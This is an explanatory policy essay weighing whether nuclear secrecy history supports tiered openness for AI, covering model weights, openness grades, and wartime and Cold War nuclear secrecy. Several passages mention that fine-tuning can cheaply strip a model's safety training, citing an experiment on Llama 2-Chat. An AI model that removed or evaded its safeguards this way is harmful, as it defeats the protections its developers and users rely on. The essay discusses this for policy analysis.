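# Comparing AI to nuclear science: open research with restrictions on the most dangerous capabilities

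## The claim and the terms it uses

Tiered openness is a policy for artificial intelligence (AI) that leaves most research and models open and restricts access more tightly as a capability becomes more dangerous. Its supporters often cite nuclear science as the precedent. Universities teach nuclear physics and journals publish it, while governments keep weapon designs secret and guard the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs. Supporters argue that the general science of AI should likewise stay public, and that the law should restrict only the capabilities that could help someone cause mass harm.

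Nuclear comparisons are common in AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds the comparison throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. Many of these comparisons concern arms races, deterrence or the risk of extinction. The argument about openness requires a more specific comparison, between what physicists could publish and what AI developers can publish, so it helps to start with what a developer could publish or withhold.

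### How a language model comes to exist

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, from patterns it has learned in a very large body of examples. Engineers set up a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers, and an automatic procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the strength of the connections between them whenever the model makes a mistake. Each strength is a number called a weight. Together, the weights hold what the model has learned and determine how it behaves. They are stored in an ordinary file, which anyone who has it can copy.

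*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of making an AI model. Developers start with ideas, many of them public. Most leading models, for example, use a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Programmers turn the ideas into training code. Other staff collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, delete duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. The main training run then takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

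Developers refine the base model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. For example, fine-tuning a general model on a large collection of radiological images makes it better at radiology. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and other people can use it to undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

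Most users reach a model through a hosted service and never handle its weights. The developer runs the model on its own or rented machines and adds other software, such as filters that block harmful questions or answers. ChatGPT, for example, is a service built around the model GPT-5.

Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A rival without the weights can still use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and is cheaper than starting over. Rivals can therefore learn from a model even if its developer keeps the weights private, because distillation needs only the model's answers.

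### What can be open and what can be closed

Each of these layers can be open or closed independently of the others. The table gives an open and a closed example for each layer. The examples about IBM and DeepSeek's code come from RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm.

| Layer | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Google's paper on the transformer | A method that a company never publishes |
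| Training code | Some of the Chinese company DeepSeek's training scripts | The rest of DeepSeek's training code |
| Training data | A full dataset, free to download | A dataset that the developer keeps private |
| Chips | Sale to any buyer | US export controls on advanced chips |
| Training run | IBM's detailed account of its methods | A run with no public record |
| Weights | DeepSeek's R1 | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
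| Hosted service | A chatbot that anyone may sign up for | A service for approved organisations only |

A company may be more open with one model than with another. According to the glossary in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), OpenAI keeps GPT-5's weights private but has released those of GPT-OSS under a permissive licence. Developers can also divide the layers more finely than the table does. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists more than a dozen parts that can be released separately, including the research paper, the evaluation results and the weights.

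A reader therefore learns very little from the word "open" on its own. The digital ministers of the G7 countries made this complaint in a 2026 statement, *G7 Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, and proposed four grades. The top grade, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires the developer to release the weights, all the code and the full training data under a licence without restrictions on use. The next grade allows a detailed description in place of data that is legally or technically impossible to share. "Open Weights AI" comes with the weights and the code needed to run them, under an equally free licence. "Weights Available AI" comes with the same files under a licence that limits their use, for instance by country or purpose. Journalists often call models in these two lower grades "open source", but the ministers reserve that term for the upper two. When RedMonk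 sorted 68 models by this scheme, 28 were closed, 20 fell in each of the two lower grades, and none reached the upper two.

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. A closed model, such as GPT-5, is one whose weights stay with the developer, so others can use it only through the developer's service or a licensed host. The difference between the G7's two lower grades matters little for preventing misuse, because a licence will not deter someone planning an attack. Even states may ignore one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

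The important difference is how much control a developer keeps after release. Toh and Jain list what the host of a closed model can do: watch for suspicious use, limit how much anyone uses it, cut off a user, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes weights loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy. A closed model can be opened at any time, but the release can't be reversed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. This is why the argument over openness in AI is mostly about weights, even though they are only one of seven layers.

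### Dual use and dangerous capabilities

A technology is dual-use if it is useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, give the example of a system that helps chemists make new drugs and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They also point out that a tool that writes bulk e-mail for a business can write disinformation just as easily. Nearly everything a general model does is dual-use in this sense, so a rule that restricted all dual-use AI would restrict almost all AI.

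The argument for tiered openness therefore relies on a narrower term, "dangerous capability", which means an ability of a model that could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were acting on a suspicion, since their tests had not established that the models would help. Much of the difficulty in deciding which capabilities to restrict comes from such inconclusive evidence.

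### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments divided nuclear science into an open body and a restricted core, and the division helped.
2. AI resembles nuclear science in the respects that matter.
3. Developers and regulators can tell the dangerous part of AI apart from the rest.
4. Governments can restrict access to that part in practice, lawfully and at acceptable cost.

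The conclusion is that AI research should stay open while governments regulate the most dangerous capabilities.

The restricted core in premise 1 is partly set by law. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, inside or outside government. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains this doctrine, known as "born secret". Nobody disputes that nuclear research was divided into open and restricted parts, but it is harder to establish whether the division helped, because bomb-makers also needed scarce materials, and people may be crediting secrecy with the effects of that scarcity.

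Premise 2 depends on which respects matter. Supporters of the comparison often cite the size of the possible harm, which is a reason to want restrictions but has no bearing on whether they would work. That depends on whether the dangerous part is separate from the harmless part, and whether a government can control it at some bottleneck. Klyman and Piliero accept that the two fields are alike in the second respect, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and an advanced model needs advanced chips, which few countries can make. They deny that the fields are alike in the first. They argue that a country can run power reactors without the processes that produce bomb material, whereas "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems". If they are right, premise 3 is false and the argument fails. But they support the point with examples like the drug-making system,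 and it would take experiments, not examples, to settle whether a developer could build a model that is good at chemistry in general and poor at nerve agents.

Hatz defends nuclear comparisons in general against the charge that AI and nuclear technology differ too much. Researchers use the nuclear case to find concepts, learn what will not work and get ambitious proposals taken seriously, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely similar. This defence is sound, but it doesn't cover the present argument, which would apply a policy from nuclear science to AI. Hatz grants that such direct transfer requires close similarity.

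The argument can hold without its first two premises. Someone who thinks nuclear history is irrelevant may still accept premises 3 and 4 on evidence about AI alone, and with them most of the case for tiered openness. But if nobody can isolate the dangerous part of AI, or if rules about it are unenforceable, the conclusion fails however successful nuclear secrecy was.

The conclusion's division between open research and restricted models is also less clean than it sounds, because some research requires direct access to model weights. Tse and colleagues give as examples the study of how models work internally and some work on making them behave as intended. Governments could therefore hinder research by restricting weights, even if they left every paper public.

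Supporters of tiers also disagree about who carries the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would let developers release weights only if there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He opposed a ban on open weights as a category and called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wanted testing to show whether open models carry more risk, but did not say what should happen to a model that fails. Toh and Jain would have public bodies decide, and they sort access into three levels. Anyone could use modest models made for learning, even anonymously. Stronger models for research would require registration and other checks that tighten with capability. Only vetted organisations could use the most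 capable models, and their activity would be recorded.

### Three claims that are easily confused with it

Some people want all advanced AI closed. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has called for a ban on open-source release of large models and compared such release to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. His ban would cover all large models regardless of what each can do, whereas tiered openness follows nuclear science in restricting only the most dangerous capabilities. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the essayist Scott Alexander criticized the newly founded OpenAI with a similar comparison to a bomb that anyone could build from car parts, with instructions posted to every household. He has since become neutral on open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026),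 he explains that he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, making anyone who had them a rival to the leading laboratories. Instead, people who download a model can use it but lack the computing power to develop it much further.

Tiered openness keeps published research open, but a stricter version would close the science as well. In an early message that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that openness should decrease as the technology advanced and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

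The opposite claim is that everything should be open. When OpenAI began, its co-chair Sam Altman promised in an interview quoted by Alexander that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He reasoned that most people are good, and that many AIs held by many people would restrain the occasional bad actor. If that is also true of dangerous capabilities, restricting them deprives defenders of tools and achieves little. Tiered openness assumes that attackers have the advantage with at least a few capabilities.

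A third claim is that AI needs an international agency. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed one modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the IAEA as one of the most common models in proposals for enforcing AI rules across borders. This claim is about who should make and enforce the rules, not what they should restrict. One country could adopt tiered openness by itself, and an international agency could enforce a total ban on open weights. The two questions are still connected, because downloaded files cross borders easily and one country would struggle to enforce restrictions alone.

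All this became pressing in 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, which led dozens of companies to sign a letter in July against restricting open weights. Models had also become very good at hacking, perhaps better than any human in Alexander's judgement, and he estimated that the best open-weight models were only about six months behind the closed ones. The US government had already issued an order in June that The Next Web describes as the first export measure aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

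## How nuclear knowledge was divided, and what the secrecy achieved

Physicists began dividing nuclear science into open and restricted parts before any government took much interest. American officials then spent about fifteen years turning the division into law and settled practice. The first premise is that this division helped, and testing it requires separating the effects of secrecy from those of scarce material, engineering skill and pressure from other states.

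### Physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee from the Nazis, began to suspect in 1933 that one nuclear reaction could set off others in a chain and release enormous energy. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard responded. By 1935 Szilard was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science.

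Szilard's fears became much more plausible in January 1939, when news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. If each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction could follow. Szilard wanted to hide any such finding from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Isidor Rabi, a colleague, replied that 10% is not remote when the outcome might kill you. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

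In March, experiments at Columbia showed that each fission released about two neutrons. The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, a leading American journal, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority and arranged for someone to ask the journal to wait.

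Szilard's circle then tried to extend the arrangement to every laboratory outside the dictatorships. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing until they were sure publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

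The plan failed because one laboratory refused to join. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already reported in *Nature* that fission released neutrons, and in April it published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Weart found several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open science. The French knew the plan only as the project of two refugees, and doubted that everyone would keep to it. If rivals published first, the team might lose the credit and the money for developing nuclear power. A mistaken American press release had also led them to think that the important results were already out. The team's estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

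A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded a year later. After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish on it much as before. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper on how a reactor could work but withheld it. By his own account, he also used it as a threat through Albert Einstein, who told the government that the paper would be published if officials took no interest in the work. That spring George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, asked Fermi to withhold a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

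In June two Berkeley physicists, who did not see the connection to fission, published the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. Protests arrived from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had meanwhile begun asking journal editors to send every fission paper to a committee of physicists before printing it. The committee would share sensitive papers with a limited number of researchers and eventually publish them under their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks the physicists had stopped American journals from publishing any sensitive work on fission, with no help from the government. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, but the German army was now defeating France.

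### The graphite measurement

Fermi's decision to withhold his measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons is the best-known case in which nuclear secrecy seems to have worked. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few. Graphite, a form of carbon, was plentiful, while heavy water, the main alternative, was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator. In January 1941, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded that it absorbed too many, and the German programme came to rely on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

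*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) explains Germany's choice differently. Werner Heisenberg, a leading theorist of the German programme, had predicted that pure carbon would have a neutron absorption of about 3 millibarns, and a colleague calculated that no chain reaction could occur above 7.8. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite, subtracted what he took to be the effect of impurities, and attributed 7.5 to the carbon itself. Fermi's unpublished figure was 3.0, from which a German reader might have concluded that Bothe's graphite was impure. But Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen discovered this in April 1941, when he found boron, a very strong absorber of neutrons, in the same make of graphite. In February 1942 an army review acknowledged the boron and still ruled graphite out, because German industry had no practical way to make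 it purer.

American scientists nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, from an oil company in Pennsylvania. German manufacturers had lost their supply of American coke in January 1940, and steelmakers needed whatever coke Germany still had. Park and colleagues correct the wartime measurements of neutron absorption with modern values, and put the German graphite at 7.7 millibarns and the graphite made for the first American reactor at 4.1.

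If they are right, secrecy kept from Germany a number that its scientists didn't need, and their main obstacle was the shortage of clean coke. Weart's point may hold better for the Soviet Union and Britain, whose scientists also neglected carbon at first. But in Britain's case, the secrecy would have misled an ally.

### From the Smyth Report to Restricted Data

In 1942 the US Army took charge of the bomb project, known as the Manhattan Project. It replaced voluntary censorship with fences, vetting and compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what their own job required. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) reviews *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. Even so, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, won permission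 for senior scientists to discuss problems across specialities, because he thought progress depended on it.

The government then published much of what it had hidden. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. He covered the physics of chain reactions, the organisation of the project and the basic methods of producing bomb material, but gave only bare facts about the weapon. He even mentioned the carbon measurements of 1940. The book had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946.

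According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, expected journalists and tens of thousands of former employees to talk, and wanted a single official account to make clear what they could repeat. That account, Smyth's book, drew the first official line between open and secret nuclear knowledge, and Groves may have put the line in the wrong place. He protected advanced technical detail, while his critics feared that even a general outline would save a rival time. Soviet engineers later used the book as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of new workers. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who judges the critics "more right than wrong".

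American officials next argued over what to guard. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 government proposal, favoured international control of uranium and thorium ore and would have let the knowledge spread. As Wellerstein explains the reasoning, people can easily hide or pass on a plan, but not thousands of tons of ore and the plants to process it. The proposal failed amid the mistrust of the early Cold War, and Congress chose to guard knowledge instead.

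In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death. Unlike ordinary state secrets, Restricted Data did not need an official to classify it. It was "born secret", even if a private citizen had produced it. The government last used this power to classify privately produced information in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

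Congress might easily have written a different law. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that about three people probably drafted the clause on Restricted Data. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, adds that this category might never have existed if Groves had not leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while a congressional committee was working on the bill.

### Atoms for Peace and the civil tier

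Because the 1946 definition included power generation, it left very little room for a civil nuclear industry. President Dwight Eisenhower changed course in 1953 with Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civil nuclear technology with friendly countries. He hoped to improve the public image of nuclear energy, open it to American business and strengthen alliances against the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the Restricted Data category and the born-secret rule, but it allowed more exchange with other countries and let private companies own reactors.

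Large releases followed with the United Nations conferences on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in 1955 and 1958. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Wellerstein's book, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge, declassified reams of studies for the first conference. The proceedings filled sixteen volumes. Those of the second filled thirty-three more, on subjects from basic chemistry and reactor principles to the geology of uranium and the effects of radiation on plants, animals and people.

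After these releases, nuclear knowledge fell roughly into three tiers. Anyone could study nuclear physics and much of reactor science. Companies and foreign governments could obtain civil technology under licences and conditions. Weapon design stayed secret. Supporters of tiered openness have this arrangement in mind when they cite the nuclear precedent. Officials created this arrangement by first keeping nearly all applied nuclear knowledge secret, then releasing what they judged safe, profitable or diplomatically useful.

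The boundary between the civil and secret tiers was never settled. Wilson notes that companies working on uranium enrichment and laser-driven fusion kept running into closely guarded weapons secrets. Officials also had to decide whether a company could create Restricted Data without having seen any, and what to do if the company was foreign. Shapin calls their answers "ad hoc and ultimately incoherent".

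### The tiers of uranium

Governments also sort nuclear material into grades. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Less than 1 percent is uranium-235, which can, and enrichment raises that share.

| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Main use | IAEA's target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | Raw material, and fuel for a few types of reactor | Within a year |
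| Reactor-grade uranium | 3–5% | Fuel for most power stations | Within a year |
| Weapons-grade uranium | About 90% | Bombs, and some naval and research reactors | Within a month |

The IAEA, which grew out of Atoms for Peace and began work in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civil material to weapons. Governments declare what they hold, and inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements, seals and cameras. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires these inspections for every member except the five it recognises as nuclear powers. The IAEA draws its main line at 20% enrichment, above which uranium counts as highly enriched and the stricter one-month target applies.

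Enriching uranium to 4% uranium-235 for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach 90% for a bomb. Natural uranium has about 139 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, and reactor fuel has 24, so the enrichment plant has already removed about 115 of the 139. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and by the standard formula, reaching reactor grade takes roughly three quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

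This qualifies Klyman and Piliero's point that power reactors do not require the processes that produce bomb material. Their point holds for a country that buys its fuel abroad, but a country that enriches its own fuel already runs such a process, and only inspection and its own restraint keep it from using the plant to make bomb material.

### Spies, and the skill that documents lack

American secrecy failed first against the Soviet Union, the country that officials most wanted to exclude after 1945. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to Moscow, and two of them separately supplied the bomb design that Soviet engineers then copied. Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at stopping leaks to the press, to allies and to legislators than at catching spies. Joseph Stalin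 even knew of the project before Harry Truman did, as Wellerstein points out in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*

Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, contributors to the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, conclude from Wellerstein's book that they saved little, if any. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the effect a little higher, but accepts that Soviet scientists would have built a bomb within a few years anyway.

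It also claims that stolen information about the plutonium bomb helped Soviet engineers get around a uranium shortage that the Western allies had deliberately created. The allies had tried to gain control of the world's best ore. The ore left to the Soviet Union was slow and expensive to enrich, though good enough for making plutonium. This is a better argument for secrecy than the graphite measurement, since it suggests that controls on material work less well when the knowledge leaks.

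But the stolen documents did not make the work quick. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the research, points out that the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the American original. Britain also began by trying to copy the American bomb, and it took longer than the Manhattan Project even though several of its scientists had worked on the original.

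Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), notes that the Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, failed in its first two tests despite having access to everything the designers at Los Alamos, the original US weapons laboratory, had written down. Livermore's designers had deliberately tried something new, so the case is not fully comparable to copying an existing design. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and judges that this barely sped up the Pakistani programme.

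Tacit knowledge can be a real barrier, and supporters of restriction sometimes cite it as evidence that controlling knowledge works. But the barrier remains when documents leak, which weakens the case for keeping documents secret. A government gains more by preventing experienced people from teaching others, as the 1946 Act did when it cut British scientists off from their American sources.

Even then the gain is limited. Dennis expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often, cost more and take longer, but not usually to stop. The barrier can also shrink over time as manufacturers build the skill into equipment. He gives the example of a method for copying DNA that once required a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Some technologies never had the barrier. In his interview with D’Agostino, Wellerstein gives the example of the computer virus,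 whose written code is already the finished product.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory directly tested how much design secrecy was worth. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, later joined by a third, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources and the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' reactions could not give them hints. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has posted the surviving records.

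By 1967 they had what the State Department called a workable design. One of them recalled a laboratory official telling them afterwards that the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The experiment took its name from the worry at the time that some unknown "Nth country" would be next to get the bomb.

The result has limits. The laboratory placed the three in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and the official who introduced their briefings doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Nobody built the device, and according to the Nuclear Museum, heavy redaction makes it hard to identify the objections in an internal critique of the design.

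Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a state with good physicists would not need stolen plans. It also indicates that the difficulty lay in producing plutonium, which the report identified as the main expense, at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also thinks design information deserves special protection.

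### Centrifuges

If fissile material is the main barrier, the secrets most worth keeping are about how to make it. Winston Churchill took this view in November 1945, when he told the House of Commons that the Americans should keep their practical production methods secret, and that scientists could not send these methods over as formulas.

The gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it, later tested his view. It played no significant part in the Manhattan Project, but engineers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain developed it much further during the 1950s and 1960s. Centrifuges were relatively cheap and easy to hide, and the same machines could produce fuel for power stations or for bombs. American officials tried to keep Dutch and German work secret by extending their rules on Restricted Data to it, but centrifuges were now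 a product that several countries wanted to sell.

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge plans from a Dutch contractor to Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Pakistan used the technology for its own bomb, and Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The case shows that secrecy about a commercial technology is hard to maintain, and that a leak about production can matter more than a leak about design. But plans alone were not enough. Libya bought from Khan and never built a bomb, and North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from a reactor.

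### Scarce material, treaties and allies

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In 1980 there were still fewer than ten. Ignorance does not explain the low number well, because civil nuclear technology spread very quickly in the same period. According to Shapin, there were 17 nuclear power plants in four countries in 1960 and 253 in 22 countries in 1980. Many of those countries must have had physicists as able as the three at Livermore.

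Wellerstein attributes the successes and failures of would-be nuclear states mostly to politics, expense, treaties, allies, enemies and saboteurs. He told D'Agostino that they don't usually depend on information that someone could write down. He also sees secrecy as more political than technical, and the changing reasons for it support his view. At different times, American officials wanted to keep information about the bomb from German scientists, members of Congress who might cut the funding, the Soviet Union and terrorists. The law on Restricted Data outlasted most of these purposes.

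Security guarantees probably explain part of the restraint. A country under American protection had less need of a bomb and more to lose by building one. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one but did not, and South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s but dropped it under American pressure. These cases are suggestive, but guarantees did not always stop allies from building bombs, as Britain and France both did.

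Governments also restrained one another by sharing technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany could present their joint centrifuge project as a way to prevent an independent German bomb, a prospect that frightened both the Dutch and the Soviets. The United States gained similar influence over Britain. Tony Benn, the British minister of technology, complained in his diary in 1968 that Britain could not pass any of its nuclear technology to anyone without American permission. Britain had accepted this condition in return for access to American data, so sharing gave the United States control over the spread of British technology that secrecy alone could not have provided.

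This doesn't prove that secrecy was useless. Governments used secrecy, export controls, inspections and alliances together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them in any country. After many years studying the subject, Wellerstein writes that he still doesn't know whether secrecy works. The best case he can make for it is that missing information makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and that diplomats can use the extra time. He doesn't think this argument is crazy, but he finds it hard to support with evidence. The argument may be strongest for the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Hans Bethe thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no real secrets but that the hydrogen bomb did. Even so, by 1979 a journalist with little training in physics had worked out the hydrogen bomb's central idea from interviews and encyclopedias.

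Secrecy probably delayed some nuclear weapons programmes by a few years at most. Scarce material and political pressure explain more of the weapons' slow spread, so the premise that dividing nuclear knowledge into open and secret parts helped is only partly right. Supporters of tiered openness in AI can still cite the nuclear case, but more as an example of controlling a scarce material than of keeping secrets.

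Secrecy also did harm. Wellerstein believes it discouraged public debate and helped the American stockpile grow to a size most citizens never knew about. It hid abuses too. Wilson recounts that after the Cold War, the government disclosed that it had kept about a fifth of its nuclear tests secret, and that researchers in the 1940s had conducted radiation experiments on people without their informed consent.

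Such harms are hard to prevent, because each decision to keep a secret can be reasonable on its own. An official considering whether to release one technical fact will usually see a small benefit, perhaps to some branch of physics, and a slight chance of helping a hostile state. Waiting seems sensible, and after decades of such decisions the government holds what Wellerstein calls an "incredibly swollen collection of secrets". Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary from 1993 to 1997, showed that one determined official could reverse the habit for a time. She released a complete list of American nuclear tests and the size of the country's stocks of bomb material. Her successors largely returned to the earlier caution.

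## Which parts of AI are likened to nuclear science and which to the bomb

The second premise is that AI resembles nuclear science in the respects that matter. To use the nuclear precedent, a supporter has to decide which part of AI corresponds to physics, which to uranium and which to the bomb. People who make the comparison disagree about this, so they favor different policies. Some would withhold model weights, others would control chips, and a few would keep research secret.

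### Released models as bombs

At a conference in Toronto in February 2024, Geoffrey Hinton compared openly releasing large AI models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report that he no longer thought anyone could slow AI down, because the economic incentives were too strong, so he urged regulators to keep large models closed instead. He warned that if the models are open, "bad actors can then fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things."

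Hinton's reason suggests a slightly different comparison from his slogan. A bomb works as sold, while a model that someone must first fine-tune is closer to fissile material, which a bomb-maker still has to turn into a device. Hinton would withhold the weights in either case. Removing a model's refusals can be very cheap, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 showed, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it never had. His comparison therefore fits only those large models that already have a dangerous capability or nearly have one.

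Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which writes free licences for creative work, and was long a prominent advocate of open software. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he likens an open-weight model to a bomb that its maker gives away and may be unable to defuse. Defenders of open models often argue that public code improves security, citing free software such as Linux. Lessig calls extending this argument to AI "obviously fallacious". He says nobody proposed protecting the world from nuclear annihilation by giving every country nuclear bombs.

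This is a good counterexample to the general claim that openness makes a technology safer, and to Sam Altman's early hope that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. But it doesn't show that AI is more like a bomb than like Linux, and Lessig's own position is milder than his comparison. He thought the models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 3, were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and he accepted that open projects were the only way AI would reach much of the developing world. Nobody would propose conditions for releasing a bomb, but Lessig named some for AI models that might ease his worry, including chips that could shut down a dangerous model and safeguards that users could not remove.

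### Chips as uranium, algorithms as nuclear science

A second group compares the physical ingredients. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are expensive and require intricate manufacturing. The amount of computing largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. Chips are also physical objects, so a government can hope to track them and prevent smuggling.

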